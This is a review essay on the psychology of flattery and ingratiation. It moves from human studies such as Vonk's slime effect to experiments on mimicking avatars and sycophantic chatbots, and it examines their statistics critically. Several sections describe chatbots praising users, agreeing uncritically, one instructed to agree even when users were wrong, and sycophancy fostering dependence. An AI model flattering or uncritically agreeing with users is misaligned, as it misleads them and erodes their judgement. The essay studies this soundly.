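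In Vonk's third experiment, likeable behaviour toward superiors made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and dislikeable behaviour toward subordinates then confirmed the suspicion. Her follow-up, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999), suggests that suspicion makes judgments more moderate even without that confirmation. In it, 129 people rated how favourable they found 20 behaviours, and they rated likeable behaviours more moderately when the target was a superior.

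People seem to give a speaker somewhat less credit when he may have a selfish motive, which is called discounting. This is much milder than the slime effect, in which people intensely dislike someone who is nice to his boss once they have also seen him treat his subordinates badly. The bad treatment suggests that his niceness was an act, and such signs of falseness seem to turn people against him. The slime experiments can't fully separate falseness from cruelty, though, because the slimy person was also unkind to people who couldn't answer back.

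The remaining two experiments examined how people arrive at the judgement. In the fourth, participants wrongly believed that the person had been more likeable toward superiors than toward subordinates. Vonk calls this an illusory correlation, and takes it as a sign that people already have a picture of the slimy character and fit what they see to it. Simply tallying good and bad acts could not produce this mistake. In the fifth, participants noticed the pattern of "licking upward-kicking downward" without prompting, regardless of how much time they had to process what they read, which counts against the idea that people need to think hard to see through such a person.

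A stereotype of flatterers helps people judge quickly but also makes them less fair. Someone who is equally pleasant to his manager and to the cleaners may get a reputation for flattering his superiors because observers better remember how he treated the manager.

Vonk's participants were all observers. The person they judged had been charming to someone else, so they had no reason to be grateful to him.

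### Why targets are easier to please

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis of many studies, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly stronger positive effect on how much they liked that person. The results also depended on whether the person judging was the target or an observer, how transparent the attempt seemed, and whether the ingratiator was aiming at someone of higher, lower or equal rank. They varied with the tactic, the judge's gender and the setting as well.

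The gap between liking and performance ratings means that a flatterer may become much better liked without convincing the target that the flatterer's work is any better. But even a small effect on performance ratings matters, because they are supposed to reflect the work.

Vonk's 2002 article, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, examines how targets and observers differ in judging flattery. Researchers can study this difference by having one person receive a compliment while another watches, so that both judge the same words. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein draw on Vonk's article to explain that targets want to believe good things about themselves, so they look kindly on people who say such things and even find them more credible. Observers don't share the target's pleasure in the compliment and more readily attribute a cynical motive to it.

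Vonk's encyclopedia entry adds that flatterers often don't realise what they are doing either. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy", in which the flatterer gets what he wants, the target feels appreciated, and neither has much reason to examine the exchange closely.

Targets also have less attention to spare. Fisher reports Jones's point that someone who has just received a compliment is busy responding to it, perhaps by returning it, and so is in a worse position to study the speaker than a bystander, who only has to watch.

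Targets may also be less suspicious of flattery than observers because most people think fairly well of themselves, and someone who thinks she deserves a compliment has less need of an ulterior motive to explain it. Suppose that honest colleagues praise only good reports, that flatterers praise every report, and that half of the people in an office are flatterers. An observer who hasn't read a report gives it a 50% chance of being good. When he hears a colleague praise it, he should put the chance that the colleague is honest at 33%. The report's author, who is 90% sure that it is good, should put that chance at 47%. She is less suspicious than the observer even though she has reasoned just as carefully, and she may know more about the report than he does.

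The same reasoning implies that people who think badly of themselves should be very suspicious of praise. An author who thinks her report has only a 10% chance of being good should give the admiring colleague a 9% chance of being honest. Fisher cites supporting work from 1959, which found that people with very low self-esteem were unlikely to return another person's liking because they distrusted anyone who would like them.

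What would protect targets from flattery depends on whether they accept it because they want to or because they find it believable. If they believe it because they overrate their own work, accurate feedback should help. But if flattery meets a need, telling them about the flatterer's motive may not reduce that need.

### What survives when people see through flattery

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested people who had clear reason to recognise the flattery as insincere. In the abstract, they distinguish two attitudes that one person can hold toward the same flatterer. The explicit attitude is a considered judgement, and the implicit attitude is an automatic reaction. Chan and Sengupta claim that people correct their explicit attitude when they notice the flatterer's motive, but a favourable implicit attitude remains.

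The researchers' university in Hong Kong describes how they measured each attitude in three of the experiments (HKUST, 2010). Participants read a leaflet from a department store that praised their fashion sense. The praise was plainly insincere, because a printed leaflet, like a computer program that gives compliments, uses the same words for everybody, and this one came from a shop that wanted their money. Participants then evaluated the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds for each question, which left them little time to correct their first reaction, while the rest had no time limit.

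The hurried participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than those who had time to think. People with time to think therefore discounted the flattery, as a theory of attributed motives predicts. But their first reaction seems to have been warm, and discounting the flattery took extra effort afterwards.

Speeded answers measure an automatic attitude only indirectly, and hurried people may just give kinder ratings to anything. A second experiment helped address this by having participants choose between coupons for two stores, only one of which had flattered its readers. Of those who chose straight after reading the leaflets, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. Chan and Sengupta had predicted this difference because they expected the considered judgement to be harder to recall after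 a delay, leaving the automatic one to guide the choice.

If the stores were otherwise equally attractive, half of the participants would have chosen each coupon without any flattery. Among those who chose at once, with the motive fresh in their minds, 54% chose the flattering store's coupon, so they were about neutral toward the store. They gave it little or no advantage for the flattery, but they didn't penalize it as Vonk's observers penalized a slimy stranger, even though they recognized the motive for the flattery.

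A simpler explanation for the delayed result is that people may remember that a store made them feel good but forget why they had decided not to trust the feeling. Persuasion researchers call this a sleeper effect, and it requires only one attitude and a correction that fades. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because learning about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes, worsened participants' explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones.

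The study that HKUST describes in its research magazine had a fairly small sample of 55 students, who read the leaflet and answered questions about the store again three days later. Choosing a coupon was also a low-stakes decision. People might examine their reasons more carefully when choosing a surgeon or a business partner.

The third experiment also bears on why targets accept flattery. Participants who wrote about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet had a less favourable implicit attitude to the store than those who hadn't. Self-criticism strengthened the implicit effect, according to Scientific American. The first result is what one would expect if flattery works by meeting a need to feel good, because those participants had already met it. If people accepted praise only because it agreed with their opinion of themselves, thinking about their good qualities should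 have made them more receptive. The test isn't perfect, because someone who has written about her patience may feel no surer of her taste in clothes.

This also helps explain the older finding about low self-esteem. People who think badly of themselves may distrust a compliment when they think about it but still respond to it automatically. They would then appear suspicious of flattery in one study and susceptible to it in another, depending on whether the researcher measured their considered or automatic attitude.

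### Watching someone else receive a compliment

Observers can also have two attitudes to a flatterer, and these can be the reverse of the target's. In Chan and Sengupta's *Observing flattery*, people saw someone else receive a compliment that appeared sincere. HKUST (2016) gives the example of a salesperson telling another customer that she has fantastic fashion sense. If the customer has already paid, there is no sale left to win, so observers have little reason to suspect a motive. Their considered attitude to the salesperson can be favourable, but they also compare themselves with the customer, and the resulting envy makes them automatically dislike the salesperson.

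So an observer may dislike a flatterer out of envy for the person being complimented, without suspecting the flatterer's motives. Envy is an unlikely explanation of the slime effect, since Vonk's participants were reading about a stranger's behaviour and had no reason to envy his boss. In an office or a shop, though, observers will often feel both suspicion and envy, and researchers who record only how much observers like the flatterer can't separate the two.

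Observers also judge the target of flattery. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, on how people see a leader who does favours for a flatterer. Participants often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They thought the leader less competent, felt less committed to him and considered his organisation less fair.

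This judgement rests on a mistake about perspective. Observers find the flattery unconvincing and assume that a shrewd leader would too, so when he grants the favour, they infer that he must have missed something obvious. But he was the target of the compliment, and it would have seemed more believable to anyone in his position. He may also have noticed the motive and granted the favour for some other reason. In their seventh study, Rogers and colleagues examined how far the harm to leaders depends on whether they seem aware of the flatterer's motive. In their fifth and sixth, they examined the type of flattery and who loses out from the favour.

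Leaders who granted a flatterer a favour generally made a bad impression, but those whom participants didn't know could seem warmer for it, since granting a favour looks generous. Established leaders didn't seem warmer. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people who know a leader have more context, and so think more about who goes without when the flatterer gets the favour.

Newcomers also judge flattery differently. In an article for Fortune (2016), one of the researchers behind a study of workplace ingratiation explains that newcomers who see a coworker flatter a supervisor treat the flattery as information about the supervisor, but only when they have no better information. When the supervisor showed good qualities directly, by seeming to genuinely like the coworker, the flattery no longer affected their opinion. So even observers don't always view flattery with suspicion, and someone who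 doesn't yet know how an office works may lack the background to recognize it.

### Being the target and knowing the motive

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about how and why others try to influence them. These include beliefs about which tactics salespeople use, how those tactics are supposed to affect customers, and how customers can respond. They argued that when people come to recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, a customer starts to see a remark about her excellent taste as part of a sale rather than a comment on her taste.

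People can have persuasion knowledge without using it. Almost everyone knows that salespeople flatter customers, including the customers being flattered. To use that knowledge, a target has to recall it, apply it to this speaker, and then correct a reaction she has already had. Vonk's observers made the connection however little time they had, whereas the readers of the leaflet were far more favourable when they had only five seconds. The materials were too different for a strict comparison, but the results are consistent with suspicion coming easily to observers and requiring effort from targets.

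People who use persuasion knowledge don't always resist persuasion. Friestad and Wright thought people use it to pursue their own aims, and a customer who recognises the sales talk may still decide she likes the coat. She may also conclude that the salesperson is only doing his job, which in Jones and Wortman's scheme would leave her liking for him roughly unchanged.

These experiments predict that a target who is aware of the flatterer's motive will have a mixed response. If she has time to think, she should rate him lower than she would if she suspected nothing. Her rating should be near neutral if the motive looks routine, and lower if she sees that he is insincere, for example because he shows contempt for people he has no use for. Her automatic reaction should stay favourable, and it should influence her behaviour more when she is hurried or after some days have passed.

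A flattered customer's ratings would then be a poor guide to how far the flattery has influenced her. She could call a store insincere on Monday and use its coupon on Thursday. An experiment that tells people about a motive, for example by warning them that a chatbot is sycophantic, and immediately asks for their opinion would measure their correction when it is strongest. Reminding people of the motive just before they make a decision should help more than telling them once at the start, whether the correction fades or just becomes harder to recall.

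It would also matter whether the participants had received the praise themselves. Observers who read a transcript of someone else's conversation are likely to find the flattery more obvious, and the flatterer less likeable, than the person being flattered did. They may also think that person a little naive for enjoying it.

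## Machines that copy a user's movements or writing style

People often like someone more when that person copies how they move or talk, even if they don't notice the copying. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect.

### Copied head movements

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether a computer program could produce the effect. Students wore a virtual-reality headset while a digital figure presented an argument. For some students, the figure repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it repeated movements recorded from another student, so everyone saw natural human movement. The students whose movements were copied found the figure more persuasive and rated it more favourably.

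*Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an experiment in which 69 students listened to a figure they knew was a program. It spoke for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy and copied the movements of half the students. Eight noticed, which is only 12% of the sample but nearly a quarter of those it copied.

Bailenson and Yee left those eight out of the analysis, so the results can't show whether noticing the copying lowered the figure's ratings. Leaving them out may also have made copying look more effective than it was. Suppose the 27 or so students who missed the copying rated the figure 5 out of 7, and the eight who noticed rated it 3. The average for everyone the figure copied would be about 4.5. A designer who wants to know how copying affects users in general has to include those who notice it.

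Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, studied how well people spot a program that copies them. In the first experiment, participants had to tell another person from a program based on only one simple kind of movement. When the program copied them, they did worse than chance because they tended to mistake it for the human. In the second, the program copied their head movements in one of three ways. It moved like their reflection in a mirror, turned to its own left when they turned to theirs, or shifted their movement onto another axis, like answering a nod with a shake. Participants were more likely to detect the mirror-image copying than the other two kinds.

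Copying that nobody notices doesn't reliably win people over. In *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2007) had 90 students greet a partner through a motorised joystick before the two negotiated a lease. One member of each pair received a recording of their own handshake. None of them detected it, and overall it didn't affect how much they liked their partner, though men who got their own handshake back liked their partner more than women who did. Later experiments with virtual figures have also had mixed results.

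*When Too Much Does Not Pay Off* (Wessler, Loschelder and Friese, 2019) compared moderate, intense and no copying in negotiations. Moderate copying earned the most liking and trust. Intense copying made people feel manipulated, and the researchers think this may have contributed to its poor results. That would be an ingratiation penalty, but people could also have felt manipulated because they disliked the copier.

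The published account of this research, *The Too-Much-Mimicry Effect* (2024), also reports that subtle copying helps and that too much backfires. But in two of its experiments, heavy copying did not weaken anchoring, the pull of one side's opening offer on the other side's counteroffer. People who trusted the heavy copier less were apparently still as open to influence, much as readers of the flattering leaflet could judge the store less favorably and later take its coupon.

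### A companion chatbot that matched its users' writing

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested whether copying a user's writing style makes a companion chatbot more appealing. They used language style matching, a measure of how similarly two speakers use function words. People who match more closely tend to have better rapport.

In June 2025, 162 US adults each chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model. Brandt and Wang registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They varied the chatbot's picture and writing style. Some users saw no picture, some chose one of seven animals, and some wrote a description that an image generator turned into a picture.

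The static chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". In the adaptive version, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and turned the result into a plain-English instruction, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Users didn't know which version they had.

Brandt and Wang predicted that the adaptive version would do better, but users of the static version were more satisfied (d = 0.35). If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random user of the static version would be more satisfied than a random user of the adaptive one about 60% of the time. Users also found the static version more personal and more humanlike. They even rated it as adapting more to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5, against 3.74 for the adaptive version (d = 0.48).

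In the chat logs, the static version's matching declined over the conversation, while the adaptive version's stayed steadier. Brandt and Wang call this mismatch between the logs and the ratings the Adaptation Paradox.

The result is less paradoxical than it sounds because the two versions matched their users about equally on average. The static version was probably copying too, since Blevins found that ordinary ChatGPT does. Language style matching also can't show who adapted to whom, since the score rises when users start writing more like the chatbot. Brandt and Wang's experiment therefore compared two chatbots that matched users about equally, one of which also received changing instructions about its tone, rather than a chatbot that copied and one that didn't.

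The evidence for lower satisfaction isn't overwhelming either. Brandt and Wang tested seven main outcomes. A strict correction for seven tests would lower the significance threshold from p = .05 to about .007, which the satisfaction result (p = .009) would narrowly miss.

### Suspicion or incoherence

Brandt and Wang's users thought the adaptive version adapted less, so it's hard to see how they could have penalised it for ingratiation.

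Brandt and Wang think the problem was incoherence. A chatbot that is breezy in one reply and stiff in the next doesn't seem to have a settled personality, and people expect a companion to have one. On this account, users noticed the style changing without realising that it was following their own, and they would have disliked random changes just as much.

This explanation fits the ratings better than suspicion does, but the evidence for it is indirect. The questionnaire came close to testing it directly by asking whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style throughout, but Brandt and Wang report no result for that question. They call their analysis of the mechanism exploratory and say that an experiment needs to vary stability directly. Other explanations are also possible. A small model may write worse replies when it has to follow an extra instruction about tone, or users may have preferred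 the moderately formal tone that only the static version kept throughout.

No question covered why users thought the chatbot wrote as it did. The closest were two items on the trust scale, about whether the chatbot seemed honest and had the user's "best interests at heart". The scale averages these with items on how reliable and capable it seemed, so a user who found the chatbot fawning but competent could get the same score as one who found it sincere but less capable.

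Trust didn't differ significantly between the two versions (p = .056), but users may still have been suspicious. With about 81 users of each version, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one in satisfaction. The low ratings for adaptiveness don't rule out suspicion either. If people judge speech as less well adapted when they suspect the motive, as Gasiorek and Giles proposed, suspicious users might have rated the chatbot's adaptiveness lower too.

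In a companion paper, *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) warns that users may read constant mirroring as "unstable, incoherent, or sycophantic". The first two are criticisms of how the chatbot performs, while "sycophantic" can also imply a motive. A designer would need to know which complaint users have, because a steadier style would help with incoherence but might not reduce their suspicion of flattery.

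### An experiment that could separate them

Bailenson and Yee's control condition would help show whether users object to incoherence or ingratiation. They had the digital figure repeat another student's head movements, and a chatbot could likewise adapt its style to another user's messages. Its tone would shift about as often as the adaptive version's, but not in response to the person reading. If incoherence is the problem, users should like this chatbot no more than the one that copies them, and perhaps less. If they object to ingratiation, they should like it more, because it isn't adapting to them.

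Researchers could also give users different reasons for the copying. They might tell one group that the chatbot matches people's style to make itself easier to understand, and another that the company uses matching to keep people chatting. The chatbot would behave identically for both groups, so a lower rating in the second would be evidence that users penalized the motive rather than less coherent replies. The researchers would also need a third group that was told nothing about the copying, in case hearing any explanation makes the changes in tone less confusing.

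Making the copying smoother is a less decisive test, although it may be a good way to build a better chatbot. One of the methods in Brandt's paper moves the chatbot only part of the way toward the user's current style at each turn:

new style = old style + a × (user's style − old style)

If a is 0.3 and the user jumps from 0 to 10 on a scale of informality, the chatbot would move to 3, then 5.1, then about 6.6.

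Brandt replayed the 162 conversations in simulation, combining this smoothing with a limit on the size of each change. Stability, a measure of how similar the chatbot's style is from one turn to the next, rose from 0.542 to 0.878, where 1 means no change. Matching fell by 17%, and abrupt changes of tone fell by nearly two-thirds. Matching fell more on public collections of dialogue.

The simulations contain no user ratings, so they can't show that people prefer the smoother version. Even if people did prefer it, incoherence might not have been the original problem, because gradual copying is also harder to notice and so gives users less reason to be suspicious.

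### Effort when copying costs almost nothing

The Montreal listeners had good reason to credit a speaker for struggling with their language, because people who don't care about the listener seldom bother. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program that copies everyone. Bailenson and Yee describe theirs as an algorithm "blindly applied to all movements", and it copied every student in that group.

If a well-meaning company and an indifferent one would both build a chatbot that copies its users, a user can't tell from the copying which kind of company built hers.

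Bailenson and Yee's figure got better ratings, but the students in the analysis hadn't noticed it copying them, so they weren't rewarding it for effort. When such low-effort copying works, it seems to do so through a more automatic response to similarity.

When users do notice that a chatbot is copying them, for example by picking up their dialect, they may credit it with ability rather than kindness.

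The people who built the chatbot may also have made a real effort. Making a chatbot work well in Welsh might take months of collecting text and paying Welsh speakers to check it, for a fairly small market. A Welsh speaker could reasonably take that as a sign that the company cares about people like her, unless she learns that a government grant paid for it. But she would be crediting the company for something it did for Welsh speakers in general, whereas the halting speaker in Montreal seemed to his listener to be struggling for her in particular.

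A chatbot can also appear to make an effort for one user, for instance by pausing before it answers or by saying it has thought hard about her question. Sometimes a slow answer does use more computing time, which costs the company money. But a program can also insert a pause at no cost, whereas a bilingual speaker who pretends to search for a word spends a little of his own time. The user usually can't tell whether a chatbot's pause reflects extra computing.

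People might still respond to apparent effort, as hurried readers did when they warmed to a printed leaflet. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same reply in their own dialect, telling half that the adaptation was automatic and the other half that it took the developers months. They could then ask participants about the chatbot and the company separately. If people reason as the Montreal listeners seem to have done, hearing about the months of work should improve their opinion of the company more than of the chatbot.

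Because adapting is easy for a chatbot, its failure to adapt also looks different. Difficulty can excuse a struggling bilingual, but not a chatbot that keeps using jargon after a user has asked for plain words. The user may decide that the chatbot is bad at following instructions, but if she knows it could have adapted, she has more reason to blame the company than she would have had to thank the company if the chatbot had adapted.

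The only effort Brandt and Wang varied was the user's. People who described a picture for the chatbot reported more rapport with it than people who picked a ready-made one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang suggest that people value what they have helped make. But neither group differed significantly from users who saw no picture, so the ready-made animal pictures may have put people off.

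## Chatbots that both praise and agree

Researchers studied flattery by computers long before chatbots were common. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer that commented on how they were doing. In *Why I Study Computers to Uncover Social Strategies*, Clifford Nass describes the task as a version of Twenty Questions. A player asked ten yes-or-no questions and then guessed which animal the program had picked. The program rated the questions, calling them "ingenious" or "highly insightful", but never revealed whether the guess was right.

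The experimenters told one group that these ratings were accurate and drew on years of research. They told another that nobody had written the scoring software yet, so the comments would be random. Both groups received the same praise. According to the 1997 abstract, a third group got plain, generic feedback, though Nass later described this group as getting no feedback.

People who knew the praise was random responded much like those who believed it was accurate. They still felt better than the third group, thought they had played better and thought more highly of the computer. Nass recalls one of them writing that "only an idiot" would be influenced by such comments.

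The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations. It is good evidence that empty praise works, but weak evidence that it works as well as praise people believe.

The participants also had no motive to suspect, because nobody stood to gain from the praise. They knew it was meaningless, but they had little reason to apply their persuasion knowledge. In Jones and Wortman's scheme, the program was like a speaker who says nice things to everybody, which should barely change liking. Liking went up instead, much as hurried readers warmed to the department store's leaflet.

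*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) summarises an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which only experienced computer users responded to flattery from a computer as people do to flattery from other people. The experienced users tended to believe the computer and judged its performance more favourably.

### Four chatbots on driverless cars

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer to measuring suspected ingratiation. They had 224 US adults discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots, all running on GPT-4o, now an old model. They chose the topic because opinion was fairly evenly split in a pretest, with 45% of people in favour and 40% against.

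The chatbots differed in stance and manner. An adapting chatbot began with a balanced view, then moved toward whatever opinion the user expressed, adding facts that supported it and avoiding counterarguments. A balanced chatbot acknowledged the user's opinion but kept giving both sides. Each chatbot was also either complimentary, with warm and enthusiastic replies, or neutral, with instructions to avoid even "please" and "thank you".

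In the sample chats, the complimentary, adapting chatbot calls a user's distrust of driverless cars "such a brilliant perspective". The neutral, adapting one tells an enthusiast, "Available data supports your observation." The complimentary, balanced one praises a user's point about hacking, then describes how carmakers guard against it.

Sun and Wang call the difference in manner "friendliness". They instructed the chatbot to show warmth and interest, and it gave compliments as part of this. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of praise from the effects of enthusiasm or follow-up questions.

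Afterwards, users rated the chatbot's authenticity on three statements: that its responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere, and that it "is pretending something just to please its users". Sun and Wang reversed the scores, so 7 meant most authentic. The last statement nearly measures perceived ingratiation, but it doesn't mention what anyone would gain by pleasing the user.

| Manner | Adapting stance | Balanced stance |
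|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic (interaction p = .033). Averaged across the two chatbots, agreeing had no significant effect on perceived authenticity (p = .81).

Many users of the complimentary, adapting chatbot expressed scepticism in their written comments. A 24-year-old man found it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously. A 34-year-old woman complained that it agreed with everything she said but added little information for or against. Her objection is about usefulness, and she might have raised it even if she had thought the chatbot sincere.

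Other people took agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One man thought the chatbot agreed because he was "making good points", not because of its programming. He resembles the author who is sure her report is good and so has little reason to suspect an ulterior motive behind the praise.

### A threshold of suspicion

One explanation for the low score of the complimentary, adapting chatbot is that users tolerate some pleasing behaviour but become suspicious when several kinds occur together. A user could explain warmth alone as good manners and agreement alone as a sign of being right, but when a chatbot shows both, a wish to please is the obvious single explanation. Sun and Wang raise a similar possibility, that friendliness could make constant agreement seem too human and therefore suspicious.

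Ordinary reasoning about causes can produce such a pattern without any fixed threshold. Suppose a fifth of the people a woman talks to are flatterers. Flatterers praise her in 90% of conversations and agree with her in 90%, while everyone else does each in 40%, and within each group praise and agreement are independent. If someone praises her but disagrees, the chance that he is a flatterer falls from 20% to about 9%, because a flatterer would usually have done both. If he praises her and agrees, it rises to about 56%.

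By the same figures, someone who neither praises nor agrees has less than a 1% chance of being a flatterer. The neutral, balanced chatbot should therefore have seemed the least suspicious of the four, but it scored 3.71, nearly as low as the complimentary, adapting one. A threshold explains the top row of the table but not the bottom row.

The statement about artificial responses may explain the bottom row. In the sample chat, the neutral, balanced chatbot answers each of an enthusiast's remarks with a dry list of risks, such as job losses and software faults. A user could easily find these replies artificial without suspecting the chatbot of trying to please. The authenticity scale combines this complaint with suspicion of pretence, and Sun and Wang don't report the three statements separately. The case for a threshold would be much stronger if the statement about pleasing users had alone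 produced the low score for the complimentary, adapting chatbot.

### How much weight the result can bear

The interaction accounts for about 2% of the variation in authenticity that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared = .02). Sun and Wang planned for a medium-sized interaction, and this one is much smaller. If it is real and no larger than measured, an exact repeat of the experiment would detect it only slightly more than half the time. Sun and Wang had also posed the interaction as an open question, because they saw reasons why friendliness might make agreement either more or less welcome.

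Sun and Wang describe the complimentary chatbot as significantly more authentic when it stayed balanced, but they report no separate test of that difference, and a significant interaction doesn't mean that each difference within it is significant. Their standard errors imply a p value of about .09 for the complimentary chatbot and about .19 for the neutral one.

It is also unclear how much users noticed the difference in manner. Sun and Wang report that users found the complimentary chatbots significantly friendlier than the neutral ones (p = .003), but the averages they print don't show such a difference, so there may be a misprint. Their average for authenticity across all users, 4.25, also can't be right, because it is higher than all four group averages.

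Manner did have some effect. Users felt a stronger sense of human contact with the complimentary chatbots (4.10 against 3.56), which also scored 0.7 points higher on friendliness in a pretest with 98 people. But without reliable averages from the main experiment, it is hard to tell how much friendlier they seemed to the people who rated their authenticity.

Agreement had a clearer benefit. Users of the adapting chatbots scored lower on psychological reactance than users of the balanced ones (2.09 against 2.75, p = .004). Reactance is the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel someone is trying to push them. The balanced chatbots kept answering users' opinions with the other side of the argument, which some users evidently found annoying.

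Sun and Wang then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. They estimate that adapting raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence in the chatbot's competence and reliability, by 0.25 points through lower reactance. The estimated effect through reactance on affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds, was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. They report this second effect as significant, but it isn't, because the interval includes zero.

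The loss of trust through lower authenticity seems to have been smaller than the gain. Sun and Wang estimate the interaction's effect on cognitive trust through authenticity at 0.16 points. If that effect is split in proportion to the two authenticity gaps, the complimentary chatbot lost roughly 0.09 points when it adapted. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate models and Sun and Wang don't report trust ratings for the four chatbots. But a user may have found the complimentary, adapting chatbot rather fake and still trusted it slightly more than the balanced one.

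The experiment is less informative about influence. Sun and Wang measured users' attitudes to driverless cars before and after the chat and found no significant effect of stance, manner or the two together. But an adapting chatbot would push supporters further in favour and opponents further against, and because opinion was so evenly divided, those shifts would largely cancel out in the average. Most people's attitudes changed by a point or less, and anyone who began at either end of the scale had no room to become more extreme.

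### Manner, ratings and influence

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a study that varied whether a chatbot was sycophantic and whether its style was humanlike, and also measured its influence. Participants considered hypothetical conflicts with someone else. In the less humanlike style, the sycophantic chatbot earned about 0.55 points more moral trust than the non-sycophantic one, but this advantage nearly disappeared in the humanlike style. Sycophancy also increased people's willingness to use the chatbot again, by about 0.76 points in the less humanlike style and 0.22 in the humanlike one.

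A humanlike style took away most of the credit people gave the chatbot for agreeing, but it barely changed the chatbot's influence on them. Sycophancy made people surer that they were in the right, by about 2.1 points in the less humanlike style and 2.0 in the humanlike one. It also made them less likely to try to repair the relationship, by about 1.4 and 1.5 points respectively.

This supports Sun and Wang's finding that agreement helps a chatbot less when its manner is warmer. However, a humanlike style isn't the same as praise, and people imagining a quarrel have less at stake than people in a real one.

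Other recent work suggests that too much approval lowers trust. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected about 1,000 usable questionnaires from people who read chatbot replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies had five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, praising and effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose at first, then fell at the levels that included praise. But the replies at those levels also sided more completely with the user, so the fall could be a reaction to the praise, the agreement or both.

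Praise can arouse suspicion even when the chatbot isn't agreeing with someone's opinion. In *When Flattery Backfires* (Sun, Liao and Yang, 2026), 167 people asked a brand's AI agent for product recommendations. When the agent flattered them, they found it warmer but less authentic. The warmth improved their attitude to the brand and their intention to buy, while the loss of authenticity reduced both.

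On a strict threshold account, flattery alone shouldn't have had this effect. People may already be suspicious of an agent with something to sell, so a little flattery could be enough to cross the threshold. That is plausible, but the account would have to specify in advance which cues count and how much, because it could fit almost any result if new cues could be added afterward.

A visible change of opinion may be such a cue. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot (5.49) and one that reinforced their opinion (5.17) more than one that opposed them (4.56). One woman found the opposing chatbot unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Sun and Wang's adapting chatbots also began balanced and then moved toward the user's view. The switch may therefore have caused some of the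 suspicion, which a chatbot that agreed from the first message might have avoided.

### An exaggerated flatterer

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, tested agreement on questions with right answers, such as the month Napoleon died. A hundred participants answered three such questions. For each, they gave a first answer, checked it with a chatbot if they wished, and then gave a final answer. Checking was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Half the participants used the standard ChatGPT of the time. The others used a version instructed to offer "praise, support, and agreement at all times", even when the user was wrong.

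Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Carro interprets this as a large loss of trust, and it does show that people will abandon a chatbot that flatters them too obviously.

However, following the two chatbots meant different things, because people could follow the one that always agreed just by keeping their first answer. Some of the 29 may have typed in the question, ignored the reply and stuck to their first guess, and Carro's measure would have counted that as trust.

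Carro also tested whether people disliked the agreement itself or only the mistakes it led to, by revealing the correct answers to half of each group. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = .0016), but not for those who didn't (p = .26). She still concludes that the distrust didn't depend on seeing the answers, citing written comments. Of the sixteen people who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout without seeing the answers, fifteen called it unreliable or inaccurate, and twelve blamed its habit of agreeing with them.

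These comments show that people can recognise sycophancy without learning that they were wrong, but the comments come from a small group. Carro had rejected 70 other participants, 41% of everyone who took part. Some were rejected because they hadn't followed instructions, and others because the sycophantic chatbot had broken its own instructions and given accurate answers. The second kind of rejection affected only one of the two groups being compared, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

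Carro accepts that her chatbot was so exaggerated that she can't tell whether people objected to its tone or to what it said. She instructed it to both praise and agree with people, as Sun and Wang's complimentary, adapting version did, but she didn't test a version that agreed in a neutral tone. If there is a threshold, her results are what we would expect from a chatbot far beyond it, but they don't show which side of it a milder chatbot would fall on.

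### Agreement without praise

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, separated praise from agreement in people's perceptions of chatbots. Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user, then rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

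In two samples of nearly 300 people each, readers' trust in a chatbot had almost no relation to how uncritically they thought it agreed (correlations of −.01 and .02). They trusted it less the more obsequious they thought it was (−.26 and −.34).

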